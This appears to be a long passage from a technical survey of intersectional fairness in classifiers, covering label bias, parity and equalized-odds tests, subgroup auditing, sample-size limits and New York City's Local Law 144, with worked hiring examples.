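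To measure the effect, researchers switched some or all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data for seven datasets, then tested the models on unaltered labels. On an income dataset, switching 20% of women's positive labels widened the gap in true-positive rates between men and women from 8 to 21 percentage points, and switching all of them widened it to 55 points. The effect was largest where other features revealed the protected attribute almost perfectly. On two datasets with weaker proxies, even switching every positive label made no significant difference.

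The experiment could detect the damage because the test labels were unaltered. An auditor who uses the firm's own records has no such labels. If managers wrongly marked some good workers as bad, those workers are missing from the group with Y = 1, so a comparison of true-positive rates leaves them out.

An accurate label can still reflect injustice. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish the potential people are born with, the abilities they develop, and what an employer measures. The measurement can be wrong, but unequal schools or family connections can also lead people with the same potential to develop different abilities, and an accurate label will record that difference. They use two counterexamples to reject the rule that a firm should equalize its output rates when, and only when, a gap comes from injustice or bad measurement,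 so knowing where a gap came from does not settle what the firm should do about it.

The dispute therefore involves a factual question, whether the label is accurate, and a moral one, whether the firm is responsible for the conditions that shaped it. The factual question is easier to answer for loans than for jobs. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* points out that a loan label can record whether someone repaid, while hiring labels often come from earlier human decisions. Hardt and colleagues accept that a label may be biased and say that passing their test does not prove a classifier is fair.

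Hardt and colleagues also show that accurate labels can be insufficient for judging whether a score is fair. In one imagined case, a lender's score combines an applicant's financial record with race, or with a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In another, the score uses only wealth, which directly determines repayment but is correlated with race. Most people would object more to the first score. But Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that race, label and score have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no test based on those three variables can distinguish them.

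### The earlier results within one label value

Suppose the label is good enough to use. Molina and Loiseau explain in an appendix that their results still hold if we condition every probability on Y = 1. An intersectional disparity of zero then means equal opportunity across all intersections. If we also require zero disparity among people with Y = 0, we get equalized odds.

Conditioning on the true label changes both assumptions of Proposition 3.1. The protected attributes must now be mutually independent given the label, rather than in the pool as a whole. They must also be independent given both the label and the output, rather than the output alone, so sex and race must be independent among the good workers the firm invites and also among the good workers it rejects.

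Molina and Loiseau say that conditioning on the true label makes little practical difference, because it amounts to measuring unfairness on part of the dataset. The algebra is the same, but the assumptions now apply to people with the same label rather than to the whole pool. Attributes that are independent in the pool can be dependent among people with the same label, as they were for Y = 0 in the example of Yang and colleagues. If two attributes are independent in the pool and both are related to a yes-or-no label, the earlier covariance calculation shows that they can't be independent within both label values.

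As before, fairness in the intersections depends mainly on the independence condition that involves the output. If the firm satisfies equal opportunity for sex and for race separately, and the two attributes are independent given both Y = 1 and Ŷ, then equal opportunity holds in every intersection.

Without that condition, single-attribute tests can miss more disparities than they could for demographic parity. The firm can shift invitations between intersections among the good workers and, separately, among the others. This doubles the number of ways the rates can differ, from 1,013 to 2,026 with ten yes-or-no attributes.

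### A perfect classifier and an unequal label

The original counterexample has 1,600 applicants, with 400 in each intersection. Suppose 300 of the white women and 300 of the Black men would do the job well, but only 100 of the Black women and 100 of the white men would. The firm predicts this perfectly and invites exactly those 800 people.

The invitation rates are the same as in the counterexample, 75% and 25%, so intersectional demographic parity fails with a disparity of ln 3. But the true-positive rate is 100% and the false-positive rate is zero in all four intersections, so equalized odds holds. Sex and race are dependent given the label here, so equalized odds can hold across intersections even when the assumptions of Proposition 3.1 fail.

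Demographic parity would force this firm to make at least 400 wrong decisions, a quarter of the total. If it invited 200 people from each intersection, it would have to turn away 100 good white women and 100 good Black men, and invite 100 Black women and 100 white men who would do badly. Any other common invitation rate between 25% and 75% would also lead to 400 wrong decisions, and rates outside that range would lead to more.

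But the verdict depends on where the label came from. Suppose half the people in each intersection would do the job well, and Y records only their managers' ratings. The managers gave good ratings to all 200 good white women and 100 of the other white women, but to only 100 of the 200 good Black women and none of the other Black women. They rated Black men in the same way as white women, and white men in the same way as Black women. The firm's records contain the same numbers as before, and its classifier still predicts the recorded label perfectly.

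The classifier is badly unfair when judged by real ability. It invites every good white woman but only half of the good Black women, and half of the bad white women but none of the bad Black women. Single-attribute tests would miss this even if the auditor could observe real ability, because women, men, Black applicants and white applicants all have a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25%.

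### Equal output rates and unequal errors

Now suppose the label is accurate and independent of sex and race. Half of the 400 applicants in each intersection would do the job well. The firm makes the following decisions.

| | Good workers invited | Others invited | Invitation rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 150 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 50% | 75% |
| Black men | 150 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 50% | 75% |
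| Black women | 50 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 50% | 25% |
| White men | 50 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 50% | 25% |

The firm invites 200 people from each intersection, so it satisfies intersectional demographic parity. It also satisfies equalized odds for each attribute alone, because it invites 200 of the 400 good female workers and 200 of the 400 other women, and the same numbers hold for men, Black applicants and white applicants. Yet a good white female worker is three times as likely to get an interview as a good Black female worker.

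Sex and race are independent in the pool as a whole, given the label alone, and given the output alone, but they are dependent given the label and the output together. Among the 400 good workers the firm invites, half are women and half are Black, so independence would require 100 Black women, but there are 50. An auditor who checked only for independence given the output would find nothing wrong.

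Monnier and colleagues measure violations of equalized odds by the mutual information between A and Ŷ within each label value. Here it is 0.19 bits for both Y = 1 and Y = 0, the same as in the original counterexample. But the dependence runs in opposite directions for good and bad applicants, so it cancels when we pool them, and the overall mutual information between A and Ŷ is zero.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) warns of a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which an organization satisfies parity by choosing unqualified members of a group, then uses their poor performance to justify discrimination. The same could happen here unintentionally. If the firm hired everyone it invited, 75% of the white women it hired would do the job well, compared with 25% of the Black women. The firm could then wrongly conclude from its records that Black women make worse employees.

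A useful classifier can have the same problem as this one, whose overall accuracy is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Suppose the firm invites 95% of good white women and Black men and 5% of the others in those two groups, but 65% of good Black women and white men and 35% of the others in those two groups. Its overall accuracy is 80%. Every intersection still has an invitation rate of 50%, and each sex and race still has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%. But the accuracy is 95% for white women and 65% for Black women.

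### Which tests detect which case

Accuracy can also serve as a fairness test. Molina and Loiseau note that the output in their definitions can be replaced with |Ŷ − Y|, which is 0 for a correct decision and 1 for an error. Monnier and colleagues treat equal accuracy as a separate standard. The table compares equal accuracy with the other tests. Its third column uses the managers' biased records but measures errors against real ability.

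| Test | Perfect classifier, accurate label | Coin-toss label, unequal errors | Biased records, judged by real ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, each attribute alone | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Demographic parity, intersections | Fail (75% and 25%) | Pass | Fail (75% and 25%) |
| Equalized odds, each attribute alone | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Equalized odds, intersections | Pass | Fail | Fail |
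| Equal accuracy, each attribute alone | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Equal accuracy, intersections | Pass | Fail (75% and 25%) | Pass (75% in all four) |

No single-attribute test detects a disparity. With the biased records, accuracy is equal across intersections because the errors are of different kinds. The firm wrongly invites 100 white women and wrongly rejects 100 Black women. An auditor who had only those records would get the results in the first column, where only intersectional demographic parity fails.

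Many auditors have no labels they can trust. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* describes how Dutch researchers used output rates alone to study checks on student grants, and how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends the same approach for profiling in an assessment framework. Comparing output rates doesn't show whether error rates are equal, because groups can have equal output rates but different error rates, as in the coin-toss example, or the reverse.

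An auditor can infer more if she has good evidence about label rates from another source. If two intersections have the same label rate but different output rates, equalized odds must fail. It must also fail if the label rates differ but the output rates are the same, unless the classifier is no better than chance.

Even without that knowledge, the auditor can work out what label rates the firm would have to believe in. If equalized odds holds across intersections, the difference between two groups' output rates equals the difference between their label rates multiplied by the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates. That gap can't exceed 1, so the label rates must differ by at least as much as the output rates. The firm invited 7.6% of applicants with both a disability and a minority religion, and 43.6% of those with just one, so the label rates would have to be at least 36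 points apart. If it invites 60% of good workers and 5% of others, they would have to be about 5% and 70%. She can ask the firm for evidence of a difference that large.

She can also examine the labels themselves. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) did this for labels that mark which pixels in an image belong to an object. The researchers damaged the labels for one group of face images, then estimated error rates without using the correct labels. As they increased the damage, the estimate for that group rose from 3.1% to 9.3% and then 15.0%, while the estimate for the other group stayed near 3%. The paper treats such estimates as signs of possible bias, not as measurements of the true error rate, and recommends confirming them with a small set of clean labels. The method also works only if the faulty labels stand out from the rest of the data. If managers had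 marked down nearly all the Black women who performed well, few correct labels would remain for comparison.

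## Which groups to test, and how much data it takes

An auditor who no longer trusts single-attribute tests has to test intersections of attributes. She could give every intersection the same protection, however few people it contains, or give small ones less because she can't measure their rates well. Researchers disagree about which is better, partly for moral reasons and partly because of sample sizes.

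### Protecting every intersection equally

Foulds and colleagues take the strictest position. Their standard, differential fairness, requires that

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | a) / P(Ŷ = y | a′) ≤ e^ε

for every output y and every pair of intersections a and a′ that contain anyone. The smallest ε that satisfies this is the intersectional disparity, so the counterexample has an ε of ln 3. Unlike the 80% rule, differential fairness also limits the ratio of rejection rates.

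The formula ignores the size of an intersection because Foulds and colleagues think a definition of intersectional fairness should protect minorities in particular. It should also protect larger groups such as women, and this one does so automatically, since the disparity measured on some of the attributes can't exceed the disparity measured on all of them. For ten yes-or-no attributes, Yang and colleagues count 3^10, or 59,049, groups if we include those defined by only some of the attributes. An auditor who limits ε across the 1,024 full intersections also limits it across the rest.

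Under differential fairness, ε also limits what an outsider can learn from a decision. Learning the decision changes the odds between two intersections by at most a factor of e^ε. In the counterexample, an applicant is as likely to be a white woman as a Black woman, but once you learn that the firm invited her, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is white.

### Weighting a gap by the size of the group

Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the pool. A classifier meets their standard at level γ if every group g on the auditor's list satisfies

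P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g)| ≤ γ.

A second version compares false-positive rates. The list of groups can include intersections, larger groups such as women, or groups the auditor defines by assigning points to each attribute and setting a cutoff.

Black women in the counterexample score 1/4 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/16. With 1,600 applicants, the firm would have to invite 100 more Black women for their invitation rate to match its overall rate. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* describes the score as an independence gap because it equals the difference between P(g, Ŷ = 1) and P(g) × P(Ŷ = 1).

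The firm that moved 324 invitations away from applicants with both a disability and a minority religion shows the drawback. These applicants are 1% of the pool and their invitation rate is 32.4 points below average, so their score is 0.01 × 0.324 = 0.00324. The score for applicants with only a disability is 0.09 × 0.036, which is also 0.00324. Applicants with only a minority religion and applicants with neither attribute get the same score too, because the firm moved the same number of invitations into or out of every group. The score therefore doesn't distinguish the applicants with both attributes, who lost 81% of their invitations, from those with neither, who lost 1%.

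Foulds and colleagues object that the weighting neglects minorities. In their example, a classifier accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The minority's score is 0.175 if it is half the population but 0.007 if it is 1%, although its members fare just as badly in both cases. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that a group whose share is below γ has no protection, because its gap can't exceed 1 and so its score is always below γ.

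The choice also matters when developers train a classifier to be fair. Foulds and colleagues tried both standards on the COMPAS data on reoffending. Ordinary training gave an ε of 0.897 and a γ of 0.062. Training for the weighted standard cut γ to 0.017 but left ε at 0.825. Training for differential fairness cut γ to 0.015 and ε to 0.207, and the two classifiers were almost equally accurate (69.0% and 68.6%). On census data about income, training for differential fairness only reduced ε from 2.115 to 1.602 and lowered accuracy by almost three points.

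Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting as statistically necessary. They prove that with m people in the sample, the error in the score shrinks roughly as 1/√m for all groups at once, however small. With d yes-or-no attributes, the amount of data the auditor needs grows in proportion to d, not to the 2^d intersections. Foulds and colleagues prove a similar result for their own measure, but with m as the number of people in the group rather than in the whole sample. To measure a group that makes up 1% of the pool as accurately as the whole pool, the auditor therefore needs 100 times as many decisions.

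This is a good argument that nobody can measure a tiny group's rate precisely, but not that the group matters less. A tiny group's weighted score is easy to estimate because it is close to zero however the firm treats the group's members.

Himmelreich and colleagues add that the weighting can discourage a firm from collecting data. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but only 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The group's score for accuracy is the gap of 0.7 multiplied by its share of 0.01, or 0.007. If the firm collects enough data to raise the group's share to 20%, and the accuracies stay the same, the score rises to 0.14. In their experiments, the scores of small groups mostly rose when only those groups' data grew, but not when the whole dataset grew. An auditor could avoid this problem by weighting by each group's share of the real applicant pool instead of its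 share of the sample.

### Finding the worst group by predicting decisions

When there are many protected attributes, an auditor can't check every group, but she can search for the worst one. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is essentially equivalent to predicting the firm's decisions from the protected attributes alone, which is a standard machine-learning task.

Suppose she guesses that the firm in the counterexample rejects every Black woman and invites everyone else. She is right about 300 of the 400 Black women and 700 of the 1,200 others, or 62.5% of applicants. If she used only sex or only race, she would be right just half the time. When a firm invites half the pool, either the guess that it rejects a group and invites everyone else or the reverse guess has an accuracy of 50% plus twice the group's score, which here is 1/2 + 2/16. Finding a group with a large score therefore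 amounts to finding a good predictor of the firm's decisions.

This task is called weak agnostic learning. The learner must find a rule that beats a coin toss whenever some rule of the same type does so by a clear margin, without assuming that any rule is perfect. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can do this quickly on all data, even for simple rules such as "Black and female and disabled", so the same limit applies to auditing. But logistic regression and other common methods often predict well on real data, and the auditor can use them where they do. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* instead uses an optimization solver that is guaranteed to find the worst intersection but may take exponentially long.

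The result of either search depends on which types of group it covers. In the counterexample, Black women and white men together score 1/8, twice the score of Black women alone. But neither a single combination of attribute values nor a points system with a cutoff can describe that group, so both searches would miss it and return 1/16.

Kearns and colleagues also use the search to train fair classifiers. One program, the Learner, trains an accurate classifier. A second, the Auditor, finds the group with the worst score. The Learner then trains another classifier with a penalty for unfairness to that group. The Auditor examines the average of all the classifiers so far, and the cycle repeats. The firm keeps the whole collection of classifiers and picks one at random for each decision.

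Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested whether fairness gerrymandering occurs in real data. Their four datasets covered violent crime in 1,994 US communities, bar exam results, school performance and income. They first trained classifiers to equalize false-positive rates for each protected attribute separately, then ran the Auditor on those classifiers. Substantial unfairness often remained in groups defined by several attributes. The full procedure removed much of it with a mild loss of accuracy.

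This is the most direct evidence so far that separate constraints fail on real data, but it has limits. Kearns and colleagues measured everything on the training data, treating each dataset as the whole population. The student dataset has only 396 people, and searching through many groups in a sample that small would find one that looked badly treated even if the classifier were fair. Separate tests also don't always fail, since Molina and Loiseau note that the single-attribute and intersectional measures in these experiments were sometimes unrelated, sometimes correlated and sometimes equal.

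### Allowing some exceptions

Molina and Loiseau's own (ε, δ) standard compares rates without regard to group size, but allows a share δ of random comparisons to exceed ε. They argue that this reflects how many people face a large gap, which the weighted score may not.

Their example has 991 groups. One contains 1% of the population, and the classifier accepts all its members. The other 990 contain 0.1% each. In the first scenario, the classifier accepts half the members of each small group. In the second, it accepts everyone in 495 of the small groups and nobody in the other 495. The overall acceptance rate is 50.5% in both scenarios.

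The largest weighted score is also the same in both scenarios, at 0.01 × 0.495 = 0.00495 for the 1% group. The small groups in the second scenario have gaps of about 50 points, but none has a weighted score above 0.001 × 0.505 = 0.000505. For this example, Molina and Loiseau measure each group's gap from the overall rate as a plain difference. With δ = 0.01, their ε rises from 0.005 to 0.505, because 99% of people in the second scenario face a gap about 100 times as large.

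The weighted score fails here only because the auditor scores the 991 groups one at a time. Kearns and colleagues also allow larger groups. Together, the 495 accepted groups would score 0.495 × 0.495, or about 0.245, so she would notice the change if she could use the protected attributes to describe them as one group.

The three measures rank the earlier examples differently.

| | Counterexample | Disability and minority religion |
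|---|---|---|
| Differential fairness (ε) | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Largest weighted score of an intersection (γ) | 0.0625 | 0.0032 |
| Probabilistic fairness (ε at δ = 0.1) | 1.10 | 0.10 |

The second firm is worse under differential fairness but far better under the other two measures because it mistreats only 1% of its applicants. Himmelreich and colleagues criticize the probabilistic standard for this reason. They argue that it defines fairness as equality but then allows any amount of inequality if it affects few enough people.

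### How many people an intersection needs

The gap in the counterexample is easy to detect. With about 15 applicants from each of the four intersectional groups, 60 in total, an auditor using an ordinary test at the 5% level has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference between Black women and white women.

A gap is much harder to detect when it is smaller or when the group is smaller. Suppose the firm invites 40% of other applicants, and the auditor tests whether it invites one group at a lower rate. The table shows roughly how many people she needs from that group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The last column assumes that the group makes up 1% of applicants.

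| Group's true invitation rate | People needed from the group | Decisions needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 33 | 3,300 |
| 32% | 225 | 22,500 |
| 36% | 915 | 91,500 |

A thousand decisions include about ten people from such a group. That is enough to detect near-total exclusion, but not a rate of 32%, the 80% rule's threshold. With ten people, the rule also gives false alarms. If the firm really invites 40% of the group, there is a 38% chance that it invites three or fewer of the ten, which puts the group's observed rate below 80% of everyone else's.

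These figures apply only if the auditor chose the group in advance. If she tests all 1,024 intersections of ten attributes at the 5% level, she can expect about 51 false alarms from a perfectly fair firm. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. She then needs about 830 people in an intersection, instead of 225, to detect a rate of 32%. That comes to about 850,000 decisions if all the intersections are the same size. With the correction, an intersection with fewer than 20 people can't produce a significant result even if the firm rejects all of them.

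Real intersections differ in size. If each of ten independent attributes applied to 10% of people, only one person in ten billion would have all ten, so that intersection might contain nobody on Earth. Himmelreich and colleagues give a more realistic example from Europe. Three yes-or-no attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities define 2,592 intersections, even without age.

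### Estimating the disparity from a small sample

Foulds and colleagues deal with sparse data by adding α imaginary people to each intersection for each output. For a yes-or-no decision, the estimated invitation rate is

(number invited + α) / (number of people + 2α).

This gives an empty intersection a rate of one half instead of leaving the rate undefined. Statisticians call the result a Bayesian estimate because the imaginary people represent the auditor's beliefs before she sees the data.

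With many attributes, however, the imaginary people can determine the estimated disparity. Suppose there are 256 intersections of eight people each, and the firm decides every application by tossing a fair coin, so the true disparity is zero. There is a 63% chance that at least one intersection gets no invitations, and the same chance that at least one gets eight. If both happen, an auditor who uses α = 1 will estimate rates of 10% and 90% for those intersections, a disparity of 2.20. If she uses α = 0.1, she will estimate a disparity of 4.39.

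Molina and Loiseau compared this approach with their own on 2,458,285 records from the 1990 US census. They trained a classifier to predict poverty and chose 12 sets of eight protected attributes, such as sex, being Hispanic and not speaking English at home. The full dataset gave them the true intersectional disparity for each set. They then drew 20 samples at each of several sizes, from 100 to 2,000 people, to see what an auditor with less data would conclude.

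The Bayesian estimates were unreliable. Even with 2,000 people, they depended mainly on α and hardly changed between sets of attributes whose true disparities were very different.

Their alternative is to add up the single-attribute disparities, using the formula from Proposition 3.1 although its assumptions don't hold. Each single-attribute rate comes from a much larger group, so the sum stabilizes quickly as the sample grows. On average, the sum was also reasonably close to the true disparity, but when it is wrong, more data can't correct it. In the counterexample the sum is zero for any sample size, and it is close to zero for the random synthetic data with ten attributes. The agreement on census data probably means that most of the disparity there accumulates from the separate attributes.

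The census test was also easier than many real audits because Molina and Loiseau had to leave out sets of attributes with empty intersections. They could calculate the true disparity only if every intersection included people with each output.

The improved method combines the two approaches by merging attributes when there is enough data. It starts with every attribute separate and considers each possible merger of two, such as sex and race into one attribute with four values. A merger is allowed only if the sample has people with every combination of merged value and output. The method picks the allowed merger that brings the attributes closest to satisfying the two independence assumptions (the smallest s*). It repeats this until no merger is allowed, then adds up the disparities of the merged attributes. On the census data, this gave better estimates than the plain sum. In the counterexample,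 it gives roughly ln 3 once the sample is large enough to merge sex and race.

The condition for merging can cause the method to miss a disparity. In the exclusive-or version, the firm invites no Black women, so no sample will contain a Black woman with an invitation. Sex and race therefore never merge, and the estimate stays near zero even though the disparity is the most extreme possible. An auditor who uses this method should check separately for any well-populated intersection that never receives one of the outputs.

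### Testing a claim instead of estimating a gap

Himmelreich and colleagues think a single estimated gap is meaningless when groups are tiny, and propose hypothesis tests instead. They also replace equality with sufficiency, the idea that everyone should get enough of something rather than the same amount. A model is fair up to level c if its performance m(G), such as its accuracy, is at least c for every group G.

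They offer two ways to handle uncertainty. Their "optimist" presumes that the model is fair unless the data show otherwise, and reports the largest c for which

c ≤ m(G) + 1.64 × √(m(G)(1 − m(G))/n)

in every group, where n is the number of people in G. Their "pessimist" presumes that the model is unfair, and uses the same formula with a minus sign. If a model is 70% accurate for a group of ten, the optimist credits it with 94% and the pessimist with 46%. With 1,000 people, the figures are 72% and 68%.

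The optimistic and pessimistic estimates can also point to different groups as the problem. On a census dataset, the optimistic estimate came from 4,256 white men in their fifties, for whom the model was 80% accurate. The pessimistic estimate came from ten men in their sixties whose race the data list as "other". The model was about 87% accurate for them, but the pessimistic estimate was only 69% because the group was so small.

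Neither approach solves the problem of small samples. The optimistic approach will pass a model that fails a small group, which gives a firm that wants to pass a reason not to collect more data. The pessimistic approach will fail almost any model once the groups are small enough. On another dataset, the pessimistic score came from a group of one person and was below zero, which is impossible for an accuracy. Sufficiency also permits gaps that the other standards forbid. Under sufficiency, a model that is 95% accurate for white women and 65% accurate for Black women is fair up to 65%.

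*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) goes back to measuring gaps, but counts only the part that chance can't explain. The "resolution limit" is the point where the uncertainty in a group's gap exceeds the gap. The paper's measure, significant excess, is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. Suppose a firm invites 30% of a group and 40% of a very large number of other people. With an ordinary 95% interval, the excess is zero if the group has 50 people, about 1 point if it has 100, and about 7 points if it has 1,000.

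The paper applies the same idea to training, by penalizing a classifier mainly for statistically significant gaps. On a German credit dataset with 32 intersections, almost none of the gaps in true-positive rates were significant. With a strong fairness penalty, the classifier predicted about as well as one trained without a penalty. Without the significance threshold, the classifier was penalized for random noise, and its predictions became about as bad as giving everybody a 50% chance.

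Tests that use the label run out of data sooner because they compare only people with the same label. In a deliberately small training sample of 4,522 people from a census dataset, 228 intersections had an average of 20 people each, of whom only five had a positive label. The paper acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can go undetected, and that the method then does little to correct it. An excess of zero can therefore mean either that there is no disparity or that the group is too small for the test to detect one, so an auditor should publish the group's size and confidence interval alongside it.

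### Local Law 144 and the four-fifths rule

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, requires employers to test some combinations of protected attributes directly. The law took effect in January 2023, and the city planned to enforce it from July 5 that year (Mobley and Flanagan, 2023, *New York City set to enforce AI law*). Under the city's rules, an independent auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, this ratio is the category's selection rate divided by the highest rate among categories of the same kind.

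New York City's Local Law 144 is still in force, but the city has enforced it weakly. The New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

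The firm in the counterexample would have to publish these results. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, but readers can compare the published figures with the federal four-fifths (80%) rule.

| Category | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 1.00 | Pass |
| Men | 50% | 1.00 | Pass |
| Black applicants | 50% | 1.00 | Pass |
| White applicants | 50% | 1.00 | Pass |
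| White women | 75% | 1.00 | Pass |
| Black men | 75% | 1.00 | Pass |
| Black women | 25% | 0.33 | Fail |
| White men | 25% | 0.33 | Fail |

The disparity appears only in the combined categories. The rule's federal status is less certain than it was. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII. The city's requirement to publish impact ratios doesn't depend on the federal rule.

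Small categories can fail by chance here too. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories make 14 combinations. If each combination has ten applicants and the firm tosses a coin for each applicant to decide whom to invite, the chance that at least one combination gets eight or more invitations is above 50%. A combination with exactly five would then have a ratio of at most 0.63 and fail, although the firm treated everyone alike. The city lets auditors leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, which avoids some false alarms but also removes small groups that a firm may be excluding.

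The audit covers only sex and race or ethnicity, so it would miss the discrimination at the firm described earlier, which invites applicants who fit an odd number of the descriptions "woman", "Black" and "disabled". That firm invites half of the applicants in every combination of sex and race, so all its published impact ratios would be 1.00.

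## Joint disparity or interaction: what audits should measure and what they find

An auditor with enough data to compare every intersection still has to decide what to measure. She could report any gap between two intersections, or only the part that the separate effects of sex and race don't explain. She could also decide that neither number is of much use for judging injustice. Researchers have defended all three positions, and the choice affects how they design audits and interpret the results.

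### Firms with the same disparity

We can compare the firm in the counterexample with two others, A and B. At all three, each combination of sex and race makes up a quarter of the applicants.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| White women | 40% | 40% | 75% |
| Black men | 40% | 40% | 75% |
| White men | 60% | 80% | 25% |
| Overall gap between men and women | 20 points | 30 points | 0 |
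| Intersectional disparity | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.10 |

Firm A and the counterexample have the same intersectional disparity, ln 3, but for different reasons. At firm A, women lose 20 points whatever their race, Black applicants lose 20 points whatever their sex, and Black women lose 40, so separate tests of sex and race would detect the problem. In the counterexample, neither attribute has an effect on its own, and the whole disparity comes from their interaction.

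Under differential fairness, the standard that Foulds and colleagues propose, these two firms are equally unfair. The case for this is that a Black woman at firm A has a third of a white man's chance of an interview, and her disadvantage is no smaller for being the sum of two familiar kinds of discrimination.

The drawback is that the firm can't tell from the size of a gap what to fix. Firm A could bring everyone to a rate of 60% by adding 20 points for women and 20 for Black applicants. The same approach does nothing in the counterexample, which has no gap by sex alone or race alone to correct. Foulds and colleagues offer a second measure, which they describe as slightly more politically conservative, for the bias that an algorithm adds to what was already in its data. It doesn't distinguish separate effects from interaction either.

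### Counting only the interaction

Crenshaw's 1989 article describes intersectional experience as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Some researchers conclude that an audit should compare each intersection with that sum. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) calls a combination of identities intersectional only if a model treats it differently from what the separate identities predict.

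Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, go further and sort discrimination into four types:

- single-axis, where one attribute has an overall gap and there is no interaction;
- multiple, where both attributes have overall gaps and there is no interaction;
- intersectional, where there is an interaction but neither attribute has an overall gap;
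- compounded, where both attributes have overall gaps and there is also an interaction.

They measure the interaction as the rate for Black women, minus the rates for white women and Black men, plus the rate for white men. Firm A scores 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 0, so it is a case of multiple discrimination. Firm B scores 0.2, so it is a case of compounded discrimination. The counterexample scores −1 with no overall gaps, so it is a clear case of their third type.

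Their main argument is legal. Someone who faces multiple discrimination can bring a complaint about each attribute separately, but someone harmed only by the combination of attributes can't. They cite *Parris*, in which they think age and sexual orientation together caused a harm that neither would have caused alone. If an audit reports only the size of the gap, a legislator can't use it to judge whether the existing grounds are enough.

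However, an auditor who reported only the interaction would report no problem at firm A. That would miss a harm Crenshaw described, since she also wrote that Black women often experience "double-discrimination", the combined effects of practices that discriminate by race and practices that discriminate by sex. The third type is also very narrow. If the firm in the counterexample invited one extra man, it would have a tiny overall gap by sex and would no longer belong to that type.

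Kanubala and Valera tested whether existing measures can distinguish the types of bias. They simulated five datasets of 10,000 loan applicants each, one without bias and one for each type, and calculated several measures on each dataset, including the weighted score of Kearns and colleagues and versions of differential fairness. The measures were close to zero without bias. Among the biased datasets, they were lowest for single-axis bias and increasingly higher for intersectional, multiple and compounded bias. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the measures are more sensitive to additive bias than to interaction.

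The experiment doesn't establish that, because how high each measure goes depends on how much bias the researchers planted, and they didn't match the datasets on the size of the gaps. Differential fairness is exactly the same for firm A and the counterexample, while the weighted score is worse for the counterexample (0.0625 against 0.05). Neither measure is inherently higher for additive bias.

The intersectional dataset also has a problem. Kanubala and Valera code each attribute as 0 or 1 and base the bias on the product of the two, which is 1 only for Black women. Suppose the effect is to approve 40% of Black women and 60% of everyone else. The approval rate is then 50% for women and 60% for men, and the gap by race is the same size. This contradicts their own definition, because testing sex and race separately would detect the bias. To remove the overall gaps, they would have had to code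 the values as −1 and 1, so that the effect moved approval rates for Black women and white men in one direction and rates for the other two groups in the opposite direction.

In tests that varied the strength of the additive bias and of the interaction, the measures rose steadily with each. An auditor can therefore conclude from a high score that groups are treated differently, but not why.

### The same rates on different scales

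Whether a firm's rates contain an interaction can depend on the scale. Kanubala and Valera use an additive scale, as do Rahul and colleagues. At firm A, being a man adds 20 percentage points to both Black and white applicants' chances, so there is no additive interaction. But it doubles a Black applicant's chance, from 20% to 40%, and raises a white applicant's by only half, from 40% to 60%, so there is an interaction on a multiplicative scale.

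Firm B is the reverse, with an additive interaction but no multiplicative one. Being a man doubles the chance of an interview for both races, but it adds 20 percentage points for Black applicants and 40 for white applicants.

Suppose a firm invites 20% of Black women, 40% of white women and 40% of Black men. If race and gender did not interact, it would invite 60% of white men on the additive scale, 80% on the multiplicative scale and 64% on the odds scale, which logistic regression uses. If it actually invites 70%, white men do better than expected from their separate advantages on the additive and odds scales, but worse on the multiplicative scale.

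On the multiplicative scale, whether there is an interaction can also depend on whether the audit measures invitations or rejections. Firm B rejects 80% of Black women, 60% of white women, 60% of Black men and 20% of white men. Black men are therefore a quarter less likely to be rejected than Black women, while white men are two-thirds less likely to be rejected than white women. So the firm has no multiplicative interaction in its invitations but a large one in its rejections.

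Independence given the output depends on whether there is interaction on the multiplicative scale, as the formula for Berkson's paradox showed. Sex and race are therefore independent among the people firm B invites, but not among the people firm A invites.

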